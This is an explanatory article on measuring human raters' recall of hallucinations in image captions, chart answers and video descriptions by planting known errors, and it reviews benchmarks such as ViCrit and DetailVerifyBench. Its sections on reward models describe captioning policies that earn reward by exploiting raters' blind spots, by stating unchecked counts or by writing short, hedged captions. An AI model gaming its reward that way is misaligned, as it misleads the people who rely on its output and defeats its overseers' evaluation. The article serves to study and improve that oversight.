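# Measuring how many hallucinations human raters catch by planting known errors in image, chart and video outputs

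## What planted errors measure, and why raters need measuring

Companies that build AI models to describe images, read charts or narrate video pay people to check what the models write. These people are called raters, though many papers call them annotators or contractors. Raters can miss errors. For example, a model might describe a photograph of two people at a café table accurately, except that it says there are three people. A rater who finds the caption fluent and mostly right may mark it correct. That label then joins thousands of others in a dataset, and nobody looking at the dataset can distinguish it from a label on a caption that is correct.

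Researchers can measure how many errors raters catch by planting known ones. A researcher changes a statement in an output to make it false, records the place and type of the change, and mixes the altered output into the rater's ordinary work. The altered statement is called a seeded error, while an error the model produced itself is a natural error. Researchers have studied the parts of this procedure separately, and some of the closest evidence comes from code review. No published study appears to cover the whole process, from planting errors in captions to training a reward model on the results.

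The false count is a hallucination. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination in an answer about an image as content that the image contradicts or does not support. This includes factual claims that nobody could verify from the image, but not omissions, even of half the picture, or hedges such as "it looks like". The same definition works for charts and video clips.

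Three rates describe what happens when raters look for such errors. Recall (r), or the catch rate, is the share of the errors present that a rater marks. The false-alarm rate (f) is the share of correct statements that the rater marks as wrong. The base rate (p) is the share of statements that contain a natural error, and it varies widely between models. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked about 104,000 sentences, most of them from model-written captions, and found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 26.6% of those from an older captioner, ShareGPT. Both figures count only the errors that the checkers noticed.

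When few sentences are false, a rater's accuracy is a poor guide to their recall. Suppose a rater checks 1,000 sentences, of which 65 are false, with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2% (both invented for this example). The rater catches 39 of the false sentences, misses 26 and wrongly marks about 19 correct ones as false, so 95.5% of the labels are right. A rater who marked every sentence as correct without looking at the pictures would catch no false sentences and still get 93.5% of the labels right.

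The same caution applies to published quality checks. Saito and colleagues re-examined 539 of their labelled sentences and judged 97% of the labels correct, leaving about 16 wrong. If the sample had the same mix as the whole dataset, about 87 of its sentences were labelled "incorrect". Recall was then 100% if all 16 wrong labels were false alarms, and about 84% if all 16 were missed errors. It could be lower still if the re-examination also missed errors.

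Raters can be expected to miss some errors in the long, detailed text they now have to read. For *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of detailed image descriptions, annotators corrected AI-drafted captions that averaged about 770 words in their final form. They found the drafts surprisingly sophisticated, and subtle preposition errors were among the hard cases that kept recurring. In a caption that long, a rater can easily miss that a cup described as "behind" a plate is actually beside it.

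### From a rater's label to a reward

Developers use raters' labels to train a visual reward model, a second model that takes an image or clip together with an output about it and returns a score. The score is meant to predict what a rater would have given. Training runs in three steps:

1. Raters score or rank several outputs for the same image.
2. Engineers fit the reward model to those judgements.
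3. The captioning model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, writes new captions. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring captions become more likely.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) followed this sequence at OpenAI to train models that review code. They say people's limited ability to evaluate outputs fundamentally limits the approach, and warn that optimising strongly against systematic flaws in human judgement could produce dangerous policies.

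The café caption shows how such a flaw gets in. Suppose the rater compares it with a vaguer one, "people sitting at a café table", and prefers the caption with the number because it is more specific. The reward model, trained on that preference, shifts towards giving higher scores to captions that state a count. Nothing in this pair trains it to check the count against the picture, so the policy then earns reward for stating counts, whether or not they are true. This is worse than losing the label, which would only make the training set one pair smaller. One such pair does little harm, and scattered mistakes partly cancel. The harm is greater when raters repeatedly miss the same kind of error, because the reward model then fits their blind spot as if it were a preference.

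An early demonstration used an automatic score, CIDEr, in place of a human rater. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote for the same image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a woman on the phone for which CIDEr gave 0.87 to a caption that seated her on a non-existent bench and 0.54 to a caption that left the bench out. The paper also compares captioners before and after training aimed directly at raising CIDEr. After this training, the CIDEr score of one captioner, TopDown, rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions that named an absent object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Two related designs also got worse, by smaller margins, while two simpler ones did not. Rohrbach and colleagues hypothesise that CIDEr penalises false objects too lightly.

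More recent systems show a similar pattern, with smaller differences. *CCCaption* (2026) reports that CapRL-3B, a captioner trained by reinforcement learning without a reward for correctness, did 1.27% worse on a hallucination measure than the model it started from. A captioner trained with a correctness reward improved on its starting model by 0.54%. The two began from different models, and an AI judge supplied the correctness reward, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about human labels.

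Rewards can also teach captioners to say less. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), captioners trained on a single overall score quickly raised it by writing short captions that avoided risky claims. Raters with a high false-alarm rate would plausibly have the same effect, since they would find less to mark in a caption with few specific claims. That is one reason to measure f along with r.

McAleese and colleagues found some evidence that many missed errors reach training data. They ran their code-reviewing models on ChatGPT's training data and found hundreds of errors in answers that raters had graded "flawless". Most of those answers were not code. The finding covers only text and gives no error rate, since nobody knows how many errors the models missed.

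### Why agreement between raters does not show recall

Most annotation projects already check their raters, usually by giving the same items to several people and measuring how closely their labels match. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) observes that annotation processes usually focus on maximising this agreement. The reason, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), is that data count as reliable when multiple annotators agree on the labels. High agreement suggests that the instructions are clear and that raters understand them the same way, but it doesn't measure recall, because two raters who both overlook the false count in the café caption agree perfectly.

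Two raters can agree completely and still have low recall. In an invented example, ten of 100 captions contain a false count, and no rater raises a false alarm. Ana and Ben both mark the same two of the ten, so they agree on every caption, but each has a recall of only 20%. Carla and Dev each catch six of the ten, for a recall of 60%, but they disagree on eight captions because only two of their catches are the same. A manager who ranked the pairs by agreement would keep Ana and Ben, who each miss eight of the ten errors.

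A better agreement statistic does not help. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out that raw agreement can overstate reliability and recommends measures that correct for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that two people would reach by luck, given how often each uses each label. Ana and Ben score a perfect 1. Carla and Dev, with p_o = 0.92 and p_e ≈ 0.887, score about 0.29. The correction removes luck and leaves a shared blind spot exactly where it was.

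Adding raters and taking the majority label has the same weakness, since three people who overlook the same error produce a unanimous wrong answer. Saito and colleagues used a stricter rule than a majority vote because, they write, hallucinations are harder to detect reliably than correctness. They reviewed by hand any sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators had marked as incorrect. An error that only one trusted annotator noticed would therefore be reviewed, but a sentence that nobody marked would not.

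Low agreement is more informative, but it doesn't show which mistakes raters made. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators reviewed some video clips twice. On the second pass through the Italian descriptions, they repeated 46% of the "wrong action" marks from the first. For each mark they didn't repeat, they must have been wrong on one of the two passes. The figure doesn't distinguish false alarms in the first pass from real errors missed in the second, and it doesn't count errors missed in both.

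### What planting adds

These checks have no source of correct answers other than the raters themselves. Planted errors provide one. If raters mark 60 of 100 planted errors, their recall on those errors is 60%, which suggests that they miss about 40% of comparable errors in the models' own outputs. With only 100 errors, the estimate is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. The test also needs clean controls, which are outputs verified to contain no errors, because a rater who marked everything would have perfect recall.

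Estimating how many natural errors raters catch from how many planted ones they catch requires two assumptions. One is that the planted errors resemble natural errors, above all in how hard they are to notice. If the researcher plants a giraffe in the café and the model's own mistakes are miscounted chairs, the 60% is far too high an estimate for natural errors. The estimate can also be too low, because planted errors are sometimes harder to notice than natural ones. In McAleese and colleagues' tests, people had more trouble spotting the bugs that contractors planted in code than a set of natural bugs, though that set held only bugs that a rater had already caught.

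The other assumption is that raters treat an item with a planted error like any other item. A rater who recognises a test will probably look harder at it, and the measured recall will then overstate the share of errors that raters catch in normal work.

Even if both assumptions hold, someone has to decide that a planted error is an error. Mickus and colleagues had writers compose answers about images with deliberate mistakes, then asked annotators to mark whatever they thought was false. Some annotators left some of these answers unmarked, which did not surprise the researchers because people often disagree about what counts as a hallucination. An unmarked planted error can therefore be an oversight or a difference of opinion, and only oversights belong in an estimate of what raters fail to see.

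### Origins in software testing and crowdsourcing

The idea of planting errors comes from a method for counting animals. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, tag them, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries tags. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed doing the same with computer programs. He suggested adding known bugs, having a programmer debug the program without knowing which bugs were planted, and estimating the number of original bugs from the share of planted ones the programmer found.

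*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, which the Polytechnic Institute of New York prepared for the US Air Force in 1977, works through the arithmetic. Suppose a program has 80 bugs of its own and 20 more are planted. A debugger finds 25 bugs, 6 of them planted. If planted and original bugs are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 25 × 20 / 6, or about 83. Subtracting the 20 planted bugs leaves 63, which is 17 below the true number. If 5 of the 25 had been planted bugs, the estimate would have been exactly right, and if 4 had been, it would have been 105. When few bugs are planted, finding one more or one fewer of them can change the estimate a lot.

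The report questions the assumption that all bugs are equally hard to find, because some turn up at once and others are missed by everyone. In that case the debugger is in effect sampling only the easier bugs, and the estimate leaves out the hard ones.

They also describe a variant, due to M. Hyman, that needs no planting. Two people debug independently, and the errors that appear on both lists serve as the tagged fish. This could work for raters, who often label the same items, but only if one rater's misses are unrelated to the other's. A shared blind spot breaks that condition. Ana and Ben each found the same two errors, so the formula gives 2 × 2 / 2, or two errors, when there were ten. For Carla and Dev, it gives 6 × 6 / 2, or eighteen.

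Later writers on software testing were wary of the method. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) describes the same way of estimating the ratio of found to missed real faults from the ratio for planted ones, and calls the necessary assumptions "troubling". It still says a prediction with known weaknesses is better than "a seat-of-the-pants guess".

Mills planted errors to learn about the program, while Gerald Weinberg, in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, described planting them to learn about the programmer. Weinberg took the idea from air-defence radar rooms, where the work was much closer to a rater's. Operators watched their screens for hours for something that almost never appeared, so the system showed them artificial aircraft, which kept them alert and gave a running estimate of each operator's performance.

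The practice became routine in crowdsourcing, where companies give small tasks to large numbers of people online. There, an item with a known answer mixed into a worker's ordinary tasks is called a gold question. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes gold questions as a fundamental and widely used form of quality control. Workers typically cannot tell them from other tasks, but if a small pool of gold questions is reused, workers can learn to recognise and flag them, which is how the second assumption tends to fail.

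A caption with a planted error is a demanding gold question. Earlier research on gold questions dealt mainly with multiple choice, where the worker picks from a few options. A rater checking a caption has to search for errors without knowing how many there are, or whether there are any. Hettiachchi and colleagues studied another search task, in which workers were asked to draw a box around every face in a photograph, and found that recall dropped steadily as the number of faces rose. A rater's score on short, easy gold questions is therefore weak evidence of their recall on a 770-word caption.

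## How errors are planted in captions, chart answers and video descriptions

Suppose a caption for the café photograph reads "Two people sit at a table outside a café. A red bicycle leans against the wall." Planting an error in it takes six steps:

1. Take an output of the kind that raters normally see, such as this caption.
2. Check every statement in it against the picture, and correct whatever is false.
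3. Choose an error type and a place for it, here the number of people.
4. Make the edit and change as little as possible, so that "two people" becomes "three people".
5. Ask someone who did not make the edit to confirm that the new statement is false, and that a person looking at the picture could see this.
6. Record the change in an answer key.

*FINEMATCH* (2024), a dataset for testing whether models can find mismatches between captions and images, has a compact format for the key, in which each entry gives the error's category, the mismatched phrase and its correction. For the café caption, these would be "number", "three people" and "two people". A caption without errors gets the entry "None", so the same key covers the clean controls. The exact words matter because a rater can reject a caption for the wrong reason. A rater who marks "red bicycle" and accepts "three people" has raised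 a false alarm and missed the planted error, but would be credited with a catch if the only recorded verdict were "incorrect".

A researcher could also plant an error by altering the picture instead of the caption. The supplement to *ZINA*, a system that finds and corrects hallucinations in captions, argues against this because image editing can unintentionally change other parts of the picture. The caption may then contain errors that are missing from the answer key.

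### Why the original output has to be clean

Model-written captions often contain errors before anyone plants one. GPT-5 makes errors in 6.5% of sentences, and even at that rate, about half of ten-sentence captions would contain at least one error if errors occurred independently.

Leftover errors can distort both a rater's measured recall and their false-alarm rate. Suppose a rater judges 100 captions with a planted error and 100 supposedly clean controls, and 30 captions in each group also contain a leftover error. The rater catches 60% of the planted errors and half of the leftover ones, and never objects to a true statement. If the rater only accepts or rejects whole captions, they will reject about 66 of the 100 planted captions, so their measured recall will be 66% instead of 60%. They will also correctly reject 15 of the controls, but these rejections will be scored as false alarms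 because the controls are listed as clean. If raters mark the exact words that are wrong instead, measured recall will be correct, but the false alarms will remain.

Captions written by people can also contain errors that nobody planted. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, mixed altered captions with unaltered ones that people had written. When all three raters of an unaltered caption called it wrong, they were nearly always right. One such caption described a bicycle as a motorcycle.

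Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing Isn't Believing* that their original answers did not have to be perfect. They tested AI models that score other models' answers, and checked only whether the score fell when they added an error. Any error already in the original answer is in both versions, so it cannot explain a fall. This argument doesn't apply to a rater who sees only one version of each caption.

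The people who check the originals can miss errors too, so calling a caption "clean" means only that careful checkers found none. Checkers need more time than ordinary raters get, and it helps if several of them work independently.

### Which errors to plant

Most published lists of error types include the five below. The examples are invented.

| Error type | True of the picture | Planted statement |
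|---|---|---|
| Invented object | Two cups on the table | Two cups and a vase on the table |
| Wrong attribute | A red bicycle | A green bicycle |
| Wrong count | Two people | Three people |
| Wrong spatial relation | A cup beside the plate | A cup behind the plate |
| Misread text | A sign with the name "Café Roma" | A sign with the name "Café Rosa" |

*ZINA* started with error categories from earlier work and had annotators try them on 200 samples. The annotators kept finding wrong numbers, so *ZINA* added a category for them. Another category covers wrong names, such as a caption that identifies Bill Gates as Steve Jobs. In a larger round of about 2,000 samples, even GPT-4o, one of the stronger captioning models tested, made errors of all six types. Testing and revising the list this way gives some reason to think it covers the errors models make.

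Their instructions also specify which word a rater should mark. If a caption mentions "two red apples" and there are three, the rater marks "two". If it mentions "an apple on the table" and the apple is somewhere else, the rater marks "on". Without such rules, a rater could notice the error but mark the whole phrase, which might not match the key. Grammatical mistakes do not count as errors.

Planted errors also differ in how they change the sentence. *SugarCrepe* (2023), a benchmark for vision-language models, sorts altered captions by whether the edit replaces something, swaps two things or adds something. A swap turns "a red bicycle and a green door" into "a green bicycle and a red door". Both objects and both colours are still in the picture, so a rater who checks off words one at a time can miss the error. If the edit adds an object, such as a vase, the rater has to search the whole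 picture to be sure it isn't there.

### Word swaps, language models and human editors

The simplest way to plant an error is to have a program swap one word. Shekhar and colleagues did this with MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions and labels for the objects in them. Their program paired nouns from the same broad category, such as bicycle and motorcycle, and replaced one noun in each caption. It replaced a noun only if more than one caption for the photograph contained it, which suggests that the object is easy to see. It never inserted a noun from the photograph's object labels, since the new caption might then be true. From the remaining candidates, it kept the one an automatic captioner gave the highest probability.

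They then showed 984 captions, some altered and some not, to 738 English speakers, with three people judging each caption. At least two of the three rejected 94.5% of the altered captions, and all three rejected 78.9%. These figures imply that an average person caught about 90%. This recall is high, but the captions were short, and the participants knew they had to decide whether each one was wrong.

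The altered captions that every rater accepted show why a person should check the edits. In one, the program replaced "laptop" with "keyboard", so the caption described a cat lying next to "an opened keyboard". An open laptop has a keyboard, so the raters were arguably right to accept it. In another, the program changed "blue and orange" birds to "blue and banana" because it treated the colour as a fruit. Neither caption is much use for measuring whether raters miss errors.

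A language model can make more varied edits. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave a caption to Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only model, and asked for a minimal edit of a particular type, such as a wrong count or a misread sign. They used a second prompt to check that the new caption differed in the requested way and was not just a paraphrase, and they discarded edits that failed. They then compared the two captions and used the changed words as the answer key.

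Fu and colleagues didn't give the model the image, to avoid visual biases, so it couldn't check whether its new statement was false. Changing "red bicycle" to "green bicycle" is fairly safe, but adding a claim is riskier because the claim may be true. One of their examples turns "A soldier" into "A soldier has no sword in hand", which is correct if the soldier in the image isn't holding a sword. The second prompt can't catch this because it also compares only the texts. They also treated every word of the originals as correct, reasoning that people had written them, although Llama had assembled many of the captions from short human-written questions and answers.

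Some wrong labels are tolerable in a large training set for a reward model that scores individual words, but they can distort the results of a much smaller test of raters. If ten of 100 planted "errors" are actually true, a rater who flags only real errors can score at most 90%.

A model planting an error is more likely to write a false statement if it can see the image. Khan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the image, the question and the original answer, and it returned an altered answer with a short description of the error. People then compared each altered answer with the original. They labelled an edit "valid" if it introduced a subtle error that deserved a lower score, "invalid" if it was too obvious or made no sense, and "score-invariant" if it deserved no penalty, as with a paraphrase. Someone planting errors to test human raters could use similar labels.

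Some automatic edits are too crude for testing raters. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses edits like these to produce bad captions for training a reward model. One edit swaps every colour, number and spatial word in a caption, another shuffles the sentences and drops some, and a third continues the caption with one for a different image. A caption with a dozen false words gives a rater a dozen chances to notice a problem, and a caption with reordered sentences may still be entirely true.

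People can look at the picture, choose a mistake that a model might plausibly make, and avoid mistakes that are open to dispute. Mickus and colleagues' writers composed false answers this way, and McAleese and colleagues' contractors similarly planted bugs in code. The disadvantage is that writing errors by hand takes time.

### ViCrit, from the original caption to the answer key

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ViCrit*, built two datasets by planting errors in captions from PixMo-Cap, a collection of images with detailed human-written captions that average 196 words. People edited and checked the 607 captions in the test set, and GPT-4 edited the about 875,000 captions in the training set.

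For the test, OpenAI's o3 model first sorted the images into four groups: natural photographs, documents (including charts, plots and tables), scenes with a lot of text, and abstract images. Human annotators then went through the candidates and aimed for 20 images for each error type in each group. They couldn't always find that many, since an abstract image, for example, may have no recognisable material to get wrong.

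Next, the researchers used o3 to review and correct the original captions, some of which contained errors. Annotators then checked every caption individually, which matters because a model can't correct errors it fails to detect.

For each group of images, one annotator replaced a single noun phrase in each caption with a false but plausible and visually similar one. The eight error types were count, material, spatial position, colour, object, condition, shape and text. Two other annotators then checked that each error was valid and clear. Each caption therefore contains one known error, and the replaced phrase is the answer key.

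The training set had no such human check. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the caption and instructed it to list the noun phrases, pick one at random and replace it with something visually similar. The prompt favoured scene text and small background objects, and ruled out synonyms and ambiguous changes. GPT-4 put the old and new phrases between markers, so the researchers had an answer key without further work. The only cleaning they describe is removing images whose links no longer worked.

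In one example from their prompt, the edit contradicts the rest of the caption. It changes a meeting of "eight individuals" to "seven individuals", but the caption still describes eight people one by one. A rater could find this error by counting the people in the text, without looking at the picture. A test with many such errors would partly measure how carefully raters read.

A researcher can check whether the wording alone reveals the planted errors by giving the captions to a model without the images. Shekhar and colleagues trained a model on only the text, and it classified 55.6% of captions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so their word swaps apparently left few clues in the wording. For longer captions, whoever checks the edit can also look for other sentences that depend on the changed one.

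Wang and colleagues tested AI models, not human raters, on the 607 captions. The best model, o3, found 47.7% of the errors, including 67.5% of the wrong objects but only 22.2% of the spatial errors. The prompt stated that there was exactly one error, which made the task easier in one way than a rater's. The results still suggest that careful editing can produce errors that are hard to find, and that an overall score can hide large differences between error types.

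### Values, units and trends in charts

Researchers have done less work on planting errors in chart answers. Wang and colleagues include charts among their documents, and Khan and colleagues give the example of changing a 15% population increase to 12%, but both were testing models. The procedure is the same for human raters, though it is harder to decide what counts as visibly false.

Suppose a bar chart shows how much coffee a chain of cafés sold, in thousands of kilograms. The vertical axis runs from 40 to 60, with a gridline every 5. The bars stand at 45 for 2021, 50 for 2022, 48 for 2023 and 55 for 2024.

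The most obvious error to plant in a chart answer is a wrong value. Unless the values are printed on the chart, the wrong value must differ from the true one by enough for a person to see. If a bar reaches the gridline at 55, a rater can see that 50 is wrong, but few people could tell 54.5 from 55.

To catch an error in units, the rater has to read the axis label. Changing "55 thousand kilograms" to "55 kilograms" makes a sales figure wrong by a factor of a thousand, but changing it to "55 tonnes" plants no error because the two amounts are equal.

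To plant an error about a trend, the researcher could claim that sales rose every year, when they fell in 2023. A subtler error is to claim that sales tripled between 2021 and 2024. The last bar is three times as tall as the first because the axis starts at 40, but sales rose by only about 22%. A rater who compares the bars without reading the axis will accept the claim.

Numbers in an answer often depend on one another. If an answer gives sales in 2024 as 55, "up 10 from 2021", changing the 55 to 50 makes the arithmetic wrong. The researcher can also change the "10" to "5" and record the two changes as one error, so that a rater has to look at the chart to find it. Unlike with photographs, a researcher who has the data behind a chart can check both the original answer and the planted error by calculation.

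### Order, duration and brief events in video

A video description can be wrong about the order of events, how long they last, or what happens in a brief moment. Suppose a clip shows a man who puts down a cup, talks on the phone for 20 seconds and waves briefly to someone outside. A researcher could change the description to say that he picks up the phone before he puts down the cup, or that he talks for "a couple of seconds". The researcher could also replace the wave with pointing.

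Raters can catch a planted error in a video description only if they see the relevant part of the clip. They need to see both events to check their order, and the whole clip to reject an invented event, such as a dog crossing the room. Some raters will skip ahead, and some rating tools may show still frames instead of the video. If a tool shows one frame every two seconds, a person's half-second wave will appear in a frame only about a quarter of the time, so even an attentive rater would miss most errors about it.

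The answer key for a video should therefore include the start and end times of the evidence, and the rating tool should record which parts each rater watched. A rater who never saw the wave and one who saw it but still accepted "points" will give the same wrong label. The first case calls for a better tool or a rule against skipping, while more time or better instructions may help in the second.

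The closest published work on video, *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025), is about training models to find errors. Nakada, Saito and colleagues took 2,000 clips from two existing datasets and had two models describe each clip in a sentence. Annotators marked any hallucinated words in the captions, then replaced or deleted them. They distinguished content that contradicts the video, such as calling a girl "a man", from content that nobody could verify, such as "in the school" when the setting is unclear. The dataset holds 1,167 captions with at least one naturally occurring error.

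The researchers also made training examples with planted errors. They sampled 500,000 other videos, had a model caption them, and kept the 10,000 captions with the highest automatic scores for similarity to their videos. Llama 3.3, a text model, then inserted wrong entities, wrong relations and invented content. Each kind of error had a 50% chance of being added to a caption, so if the draws were independent, about one caption in eight received no error. None of the three categories specifically covers order, duration or brief events. The similarity score also could not guarantee that the original captions were free of errors.

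Nakada and colleagues compared the two kinds of data by training the same model on each. They measured how well it marked false words with F0.5, a score that combines precision (the share of marked words that are really false) with recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

The formula gives precision more weight. The model scored 55.6% with 500 human-marked examples and 42.5% with 500 planted errors. It needed about 5,000 planted errors to pass 55.8%. On this test, it therefore took roughly ten planted errors to match one natural error that a person had marked.

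One explanation is that the planted errors did not closely resemble natural ones, but the two sets also differed in other ways. The human-marked examples presumably came from the same collection as the test, while the planted errors were in captions of different videos, generated by a different captioning model. Mistakes in the unchecked captions could also have lowered the score. The comparison does not measure how many errors human raters catch, because it treats their marks as the correct answers.

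### Why omissions need a different test

Unlike these errors, an omission leaves nothing false for a rater to mark. Khan and colleagues include a type of edit that removes an important detail, turning "a red striped hat on a table" into "a hat on a table". The shorter description is worse but still true, so a rater asked to mark false statements would be right to leave it unmarked. Counting it as a missed error would make the rater's recall look too low.

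Every caption leaves out almost everything in the picture, so before testing for omissions, a researcher has to decide which details matter, ideally by listing the facts that a good answer must include. They can then check that the original answer covers the list, delete one of those facts from the answer and ask raters whether anything important is missing. The answer key records the deleted fact instead of a false phrase. If a rater names a different missing detail, someone has to judge whether it matters before counting it as a false alarm. Omission results should be scored separately from recall on hallucinations.

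Some deletions create ordinary errors. If an answer about the coffee chart reads "sales rose every year except 2023" and the researcher deletes "except 2023", the remaining statement is false, and a rater can mark it.

Another option is to show raters the full and shortened answers side by side and ask which is better, as they often do when labeling data for reward models. This test is easier because raters can see in the full answer what is missing from the shortened one.

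## Whether planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones

Planted errors need to be about as hard to catch as natural ones. They may not be if they read oddly, are of a kind that models seldom make, or are easier or harder to see in the picture than natural errors.

A planted error that reads oddly makes recall look too high, because a rater can catch it without the picture. For example, the ViCrit caption mentions seven people but describes eight. Natural errors tend to read smoothly. Saito and colleagues used Llama-4, a model that reads both text and images, to measure how probable each sentence in their dataset was. They paired the sentences with random pictures to limit the pictures' influence, and Llama-4 assigned higher probabilities to false sentences than to true ones. They cite earlier findings that captioners often hallucinate by ignoring the picture and writing what would be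 plausible in such a text.

Planting errors that differ from the model's usual ones can make measured recall too high or too low. It will be too high if a researcher plants nonexistent vases in the foreground but the model mostly misjudges which way small figures in the background are facing. It will be too low if the researcher plants miscounts in crowds, which the model rarely makes. Reweighting the results by error type can correct a wrong mix, as long as the test includes some errors of every type.

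Reweighting does not help when errors of the same type differ in how visible they are. Anyone who looks at an image of two people at a table can reject "three people", but few raters will notice when a crowd of twelve is described as eleven. This bias can also make planted errors either easier or harder to catch than real ones. In the code-review tests by McAleese and colleagues, the planted bugs were harder to catch.

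### DetailVerifyBench and its text-only filter

The closest comparison of planted and natural errors in image captions is in *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from ViCrit's. The paper tested AI models, not human raters.

The study used 1,000 images, 200 each of screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Gemini 3 Pro described them in captions that averaged about 200 words. Annotators from a professional company then corrected the false statements and left the rest of the wording unchanged. Comparing the two versions showed where the natural errors were, and the corrected version served as a clean caption in which to plant errors.

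The planting ran as a loop between two models:

1. Gemini 3 Flash looked for places in the clean caption where an error would be likely, proposed replacements that fitted the context, and chose one for each place.
2. GPT-5.2 read the altered caption without the image and tried to find the planted errors from the text alone.
3. The researchers removed the errors it found and told Gemini 3 Flash which ones they were and why GPT-5.2 had caught them.
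4. Gemini 3 Flash planted errors again with this feedback. After two rounds, the surviving errors went into the test.

The detectors had to copy each caption and mark the false words. Before filtering, GPT-5.2 with the image found 75% of the planted tokens (words or parts of words). Its recall dropped to 64% after one round of filtering, 53% after two and 52% after three. GPT-5.2 was also the filter, so it might have removed only the errors it was good at finding. However, the recall of another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, fell similarly, from 71% to 56% after one round and 47% after both two and three. The text had evidently contained clues, and two rounds removed nearly all the clues this filter could find.

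The filtered errors were still much easier for most models to find than natural ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 66% of planted tokens and 12% of natural ones, and GPT-5.4 found 61% and 9%. Before filtering, GPT-5.2's recall was 75% on planted errors and 8% on natural ones, and the filter closed only about a third of that gap.

Claude Opus 4.6 had no such gap, with a recall of 7% on both sets. This is weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard, because a model that finds so few errors has little room to do worse on one of them. Misread text was the only type of natural error it found at all often, and it caught 30% of those errors but 10% of the planted errors of the same type.

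### How much of the gap is due to scoring

Several features of the test could have widened the gap, including how it scored captions without errors. About 37% of Gemini 3 Pro's original captions had no false tokens to find, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they scored recall on them. They may have counted it as zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's overall recall on natural errors was 12%, but its recall was higher than that for every reported error type except colour. Spatial relations were the most common type, so an ordinary average over the errors would have been higher than 12%. If clean captions did count as zero, recall on captions with errors was about 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 14% for GPT-5.4, still far below the results on planted errors.

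The mix of error types also differed. The natural set had only eight errors about the scene and one about the camera, such as a wrong viewing angle, while the planted set had 86 and 92. But the gap also appears within each of the eight types that the two sets can be compared on:

| Error type | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, natural | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, planted | GPT-5.4, natural | GPT-5.4, planted |
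|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 17% | 59% | 13% | 63% |
| Colour | 11% | 73% | 7% | 70% |
| Category of object | 17% | 63% | 11% | 58% |
| Shape | 21% | 62% | 11% | 57% |
| Material | 22% | 57% | 9% | 63% |
| Spatial relation | 13% | 62% | 12% | 56% |
| Misread text | 37% | 87% | 26% | 86% |
| Other | 15% | 66% | 12% | 65% |

For both models, recall was lower on the easiest type of natural error than on the hardest type of planted error in the table, so no reweighting of these eight types could make average recall equal for natural and planted errors.

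Density, or how many errors a caption contains, matters more for precision than for recall. The counts on the *DetailVerifyBench* project page imply that only about 1.6% of the words in the original captions were false. When false words are that rare, a few false alarms are enough to sharply lower a detector's precision and any score that combines precision and recall. Recall is the share of false words that the detector catches, so density does not change it automatically, but it could do so indirectly. For example, a model that always marks two phrases per caption will have lower recall on captions with more errors.

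A detector's recall also depends on exactly which words it marks. Planted errors have clear boundaries because the planting model records what it changed, but the boundaries of a natural error depend on how the annotator corrected it. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) used a dataset of text-only answers in which several people had marked the hallucinations. They compared each person's marks with those of a majority of the others, and the average F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, was only 0.65. Differences in boundaries could therefore lower a detector's recall on natural errors, but they could hardly account for a fall from 66% to 12%. The natural errors were about two words long on average, so a detector that found every error but marked only one of its two words would still have a recall of about 50%.

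Most of the gap is therefore probably real for these models. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that planted errors are local changes to a clean text, whereas natural ones are entangled with how the caption was generated. Natural errors may also be harder to catch because they occur where the captioner went wrong, and other models may well go wrong there too, while a planted error replaces something the captioner or the annotator saw correctly. In one of their examples, the caption for a Mac screenshot mentions a Safari icon that isn't in the row of icons on the screen. Most models accepted the error, presumably because the icon is usually there.

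Human raters may not have the same weaknesses as the models. A rater who checks the icons one by one will easily find that error, but one who only glances at them might make the same assumption the models did. The gap could be smaller for human raters, absent or reversed.

Other tests of models point in the same direction as *DetailVerifyBench*, though less clearly. Saito and colleagues measured how well detectors tell true sentences from false ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. On planted errors, GPT-5-mini scored 92.4 on SugarCrepe and 94.6 on FOIL, the word-swap captions by Shekhar and colleagues. On natural errors, it scored between 55 and 82, depending on which model had written the captions, and 85.4 on an older dataset whose errors all came from a single model. The planted sets had shorter and simpler sentences, which could explain part of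 the difference.

Within the range from 55 to 82, GPT-5-mini did worst on captions by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two of the strongest captioners in the study. Saito and colleagues conclude that better captioners make errors that are harder to detect. Planted errors that were realistic for last year's captioner may therefore be too easy for raters who check this year's.

Even unrealistic errors can show which detector is better. In *DetailVerifyBench*, the models ranked in nearly the same order by recall on both sets (rank correlation 0.947, where 1 means an identical order). If the same were true of people, a team could use planted errors to identify its weakest raters, even if the resulting estimate of how many errors the team misses were wrong.

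### Sets of natural errors leave out the ones nobody caught

Any comparison of planted errors with natural ones is partly circular, because a researcher can only include natural errors that somebody has found, and those are likely to be easier to catch.

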